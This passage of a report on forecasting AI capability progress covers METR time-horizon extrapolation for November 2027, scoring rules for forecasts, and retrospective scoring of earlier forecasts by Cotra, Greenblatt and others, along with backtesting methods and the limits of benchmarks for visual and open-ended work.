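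A developer could cross pretrained models with RL recipes in the same way. Suppose an old release scores 40% and a new one 70%, both with the same token limit. Suppose also that the old pretrained model scores 50% with the new RL, and the new pretrained model scores 55% with the old RL. The new RL adds 10 points to the old model's score and 15 to the new one's, so it explains between a third and a half of the 30-point gain. Running the old recipe on a new model costs money, but the developer could do the comparison on smaller versions of both models.

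Several less expensive disclosures would also help:

| Disclosure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Scores just before and after the RL stage, at several token limits | RL's gain at equal length and at full length |
| RL and pretraining compute for each release, in operations | Whether RL has caught up, and how much each further gain costs |
| Which releases share a pretrained model | Which comparisons hold pretraining constant |
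| Loss plotted against training compute, which Raschka asks for | Whether pretraining improved through scale or better methods |
| Average tokens and cost per task in each benchmark result | How much progress depends on more expensive inference |

The scores before and after RL matter most, because developers already have the checkpoints from both stages and need only test them. Neither Pachocki's nor Kaplan's loss curves include these scores. For vision-language models, the developer would have to report visual benchmarks separately and rerun them without the images. Loss on code doesn't show whether a new vision encoder, more image data or RL made a model better at reading charts.

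## Making a forecast and scoring it

A useful forecast of AI progress specifies a quantity that somebody will measure, a date, and a range with a stated probability. Extending the recent trend in METR's time horizon gives about 270 hours for November 2027, although other reasonable assumptions give anywhere from about 40 to 600 hours. Past forecasts have been both too high and too low, and some are hard to score because the test changed before the forecast date. Nearly all of them concern text tasks that software can check, so they are a poor guide to progress on visual or open-ended work.

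### Settling the terms in advance

A forecaster should write down five things before anyone knows the result:

1. Name the quantity and the date. Nobody can score "models will be much better at long tasks", but anyone can score "the highest 50% time horizon that METR publishes for a public model by 30 November 2027".
2. Choose the trend window, which is the stretch of past results to extend, and give a reason for it.
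3. State a range as well as a central estimate, with the probability that the result will fall inside it.
4. List the events that would break the trend.
5. Fix the scoring rule, including what to do if the evaluator revises or withdraws the test.

The last step matters because tests change often. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as a forecast of capability milestones and became an audit of the data. Benchmark versions and testing methods had changed, and many results depended on a few sources. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some others were no longer available. A forecaster can prepare for this by naming a fallback, such as the score on the old tasks or the opinion of an agreed referee.

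Checking a second trend also helps. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, recommends more confidence when independent trends agree and less when they don't. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are only partly independent, because both depend heavily on programming.

### A time horizon for November 2027

If a horizon of $H_0$ hours doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

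$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

METR's figures for November 2026 are a horizon of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. A year is 3.33 doublings, so the forecast is 27 × 10.1, or about 272 hours. With METR's original doubling time of seven months it is only 89 hours. The windows that METR used in January 2026 give a wider spread:

| Trend window | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2027 (hours) |
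|---|---|---|
| Models since 2024, January estimate | 89 days | 463 |
| METR's November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months | 272 |
| Models since 2023, January estimate | 131 days | 186 |
| Models since 2019, January estimate | 196 days | 98 |
| METR's first estimate, 2025 | 7 months | 89 |

The choice of window changes the forecast about fivefold. A short window reflects current training methods but contains few models, while a long one includes models as old as GPT-2. The 3.6-month estimate is probably the best central value for a one-year forecast because it uses the newest results, with seven months as a slow case.

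Today's level is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that a systematic error in the human times could make horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Applying this factor to the forecasts from both growth rates widens the range from 89–272 hours to 39–626 hours. But the errors in level and growth rate are unlikely to both be large in the same direction. If the forecaster treats them as independent and combines them on a logarithmic scale, the range narrows to about 57–424 hours, centred on 155.

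A forecast of how much work a model can do needs to include the error in the level, but a forecast of METR's published number does not. If METR's human times are all too short by the same factor, its published horizons will be too short both this year and next. A change of tasks is a bigger danger to a forecast of the published number, since METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% with the January 2026 update.

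### What would break the trend

The most discussed reason for faster growth is that AI now does part of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to examine this. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Google DeepMind reported no similar speed-up in its progress.

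Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A forecaster can include a milder version as a scenario. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 1.8 halfway through the year, the forecast for November 2027 would rise from 272 hours to 864. If the doubling time rose to 7.2 months instead, the forecast would fall to 153 hours. The forecaster should apply the change only to future months, because the 3.6-month trend already includes any acceleration so far.

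Growth could slow if developers ran short of compute or of good training tasks, as Ord and Epoch AI have argued about RL. Measurement could also become impractical before the trend ends. Timing two people on each of 50 new tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, even if everyone succeeded.

Time horizons may stop making sense for very long tasks. Cotra argued in March 2026 that a month of software work is much easier to divide among several workers than an hour of debugging. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage the others and make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. But if this approach did work, the horizon could jump from weeks to years without any comparable improvement in the model.

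### Why percentages need a different curve

A time horizon has no upper limit, while a percentage has to level off at or before 100%. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, whose freelance projects include a lot of visual work, rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. These are three ways to extend it by another 13 months:

| Assumption about the next 13 months | Forecast for December 2027 (%) |
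|---|---|
| Score multiplies by the same factor (16.5) | 682 |
| Score rises by the same number of points (38.8) | 80 |
| Log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, rise by the same amount | 95 |

The first result is impossible, and the second method's forecast would exceed 100% before the end of 2028. Only the third method's forecast levels off as it approaches 100%, as it should. That method still assumes that every project is achievable and that the test setup stays the same, although the evaluators changed the setup considerably during the first 13 months. The uncertainty is therefore at least as large as the difference between 80% and 95%.

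A small gain in per-step accuracy can greatly increase the length of the tasks an agent can finish. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) disputes the exponential trend, but cites earlier work that explains how one could arise. Suppose an agent completes each step of a task with probability $p$, and one mistake ruins the task. Its horizon, the task length it has an even chance of finishing, is $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$ steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Real agents notice and correct some of their mistakes, so this is only a rough model.

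### Rules that reward honest forecasts

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The most common proper rule for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 25% scores 0.06 if the event doesn't happen and 0.56 if it does. Nguyen and Fithian used proper scoring rules to compare ways of estimating time horizons.

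For a range from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the result $x$ with probability $1-\alpha$, the interval score is

$$S = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times (\text{distance from } x \text{ to the range, if outside})$$

The first term penalizes wide ranges and the second penalizes misses. For time horizons, it makes sense to measure range widths and misses in doublings. If the result is 200 hours, forecasts of 100 and 300 hours are both off by 100 hours, but the first is off by 1 doubling and the second by 0.58.

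Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, like degrees of temperature. For example, Nguyen and Fithian found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The forecaster should therefore choose the unit before seeing the result.

### How earlier forecasts did

In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon any model would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend of slightly under two doublings a year implied a little less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because progress seemed to have sped up. The forecast's 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours.

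Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time. By March, Cotra, who had since joined METR, considered the forecast much too low and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it.

With less than a month of the year left, METR's figure for public models has risen to 27 hours, very close to the original median. But METR measured it on new and harder tasks, and converting Claude Fable 5.2's ECI score into a time horizon gives about 100 hours. The interval score for Cotra's January range depends heavily on which figure is used. The second row is a forecast invented for comparison.

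| 60% range | Score if the answer is 27 hours | Score if the answer is 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 15–40 hours (Cotra) | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| 10–100 hours | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The January forecast did better than the revision when scored against METR's published figure. The revision relied mainly on a single model's very uncertain horizon, which was weak evidence for changing the forecast about fourfold.

Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts first erred in the other direction. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt wrote that he had thought a great increase in RL could plausibly bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. METR measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes (tdko, *tdko's Shortform*, 2025), which was 1.8 doublings short. Eight hours was Greenblatt's fast case, not his central forecast, but he had also expected somewhat more progress on software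 agents than he saw.

He then predicted a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years. Starting from 2 hours 17 minutes, this gives 15.5 hours for November 2026, well below METR's 27. Starting from the 3 hours 34 minutes that METR later gave the same model, it gives 24 hours, which is nearly right. A growth forecast can look poor simply because the evaluator later revised the starting point.

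A commenter in tdo's thread checked another forecast, from *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, but the best score then was about 75%. The record was still only 80.9% the following February.

The early 2026 prediction that horizon growth would slow once RL took up a sizeable share of compute has not come true so far. Its author allowed for a slowdown as late as 2027, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. The reasoning behind it is even harder to test, because faster progress in pretraining could have hidden a slowdown in the gains from RL.

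Companies sometimes score their own forecasts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared in September that the company had met its goal of having an automated "research intern" by that month. OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't set a minimum success rate, so a system that completed such tasks only one time in five might qualify. OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, would be easier to score if the company published the tasks and the pass mark now.

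### Backtesting on old models

A forecaster can also test a method on past results by hiding the later ones and predicting them from the earlier ones. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* with 38 language models and six text benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups.

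Their simplest methods fit an S-shaped curve directly to the release date or to the training compute. The others take two steps. They first fit a straight line from date or compute to a general measure of capability, then an S-shaped curve from capability to benchmark score:

$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ez + f)}}$$

Here $x$ is the date or the logarithm of compute, $z$ is capability, $y$ is the score, and the other letters in the exponent and the line are fitted constants, including the $e$ before $z$. The researchers measured capability with either Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer, or the first principal component, the single number that best summarizes a model's scores on several benchmarks.

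| Typical error for the best models (points) | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

These are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses. In both two-step methods, forecasts based on release date had smaller errors than those based on compute, perhaps because release date also reflects improvements in algorithms. The table has no row for repeating the last score, so it doesn't show how much the methods improve on that baseline. Some test periods were only two months long, and errors over a year would probably be larger.

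Pimpale and colleagues then used release date and Elo to forecast three agent benchmarks. They predicted that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026. The record in February was 80.9%, which was 6 points lower but within the backtest's typical error. They expected a score of 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Claude Mythos, which METR added to its chart in May, scored 93.9%.

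That was a good forecast of the score, but not necessarily of programming ability. About 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed, so a model must pass at least 50 or so of the flawed ones to reach 93.9%, which is easier if it has memorized the solutions. The forecast for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, was much less certain. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match its expert baseline around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

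They also gave a lower forecast of 54% on SWE-bench Verified for agents in a simple scaffold with a limit of 50 messages. Public leaderboards can't be used to score that forecast because their best entries use much stronger scaffolds. Scoring it would require running the newer models in the original scaffold.

### Tasks that need judgement

All of these trends rely on tasks with checkable answers. For its November 2026 update, METR added a few research tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged that none would be useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

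According to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Such a rating is more useful for forecasting than the number of usable evaluations, which shows no trend while it stays at zero. If staff rejected all 20 designs they judged, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. METR has too few evaluation-design tasks to estimate how fast models are improving at them.

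Gains from RL on work of this kind are likely to be slower, because each training step needs a score and it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, which would have taken 200 years if scoring each step had taken a week. Developers can avoid the wait by using another model to score the work, but the AI judge on the Remote Labor Index greatly exaggerated the progress of newer models.

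An agent's success on a task depends on more than whether software can check the answer. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software. Software can usually test code, so those failures probably have more to do with the difficulty or unfamiliarity of the work. An average over all research tasks would be a poor forecast for either kind of task.

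Growth rates may differ as well as levels. Naam argues that from June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% reliability on the company's own work grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Four months is a short period, and the mix of tasks staff gave agents may have changed. Even so, anyone applying METR's doubling time to ordinary work needs evidence that agents improve at the same rate on that work.

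### Forecasting visual and open-ended work

The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence that progress extends beyond tasks with automatic checks. People judge its animations, drawings and other projects, and the best score rose by almost 39 points in 13 months. But each project has a client's brief and a professional's finished version, which make success much easier to recognize than in research planning. Models may therefore improve faster at work like producing a drawing to a client's specification than at work like deciding what to design.

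For visual computer use, the public record is too short to establish a reliable trend. On OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reported 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Another step of the same size would give about 79%. But if these scores count whole tasks, each has a standard error of more than 4 points on 108 tasks. The 6.9-point gain could then easily be noise, unless task-by-task results show a consistent improvement. Running four or five successive releases in the same scaffold would give a much better basis for a forecast.

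Until such results exist, a forecaster could use the software trend as an upper scenario. Suppose the best model today has a one-hour horizon on a set of visual design tasks. In a year, that horizon would grow to about 10 hours at METR's doubling time, grow to about 3 hours at half that pace, or stay at 1 hour with no progress. This range is wide, but repeating the test once after six months would distinguish fairly well between the fastest case, which would have reached 3.2 hours by then, and no progress.
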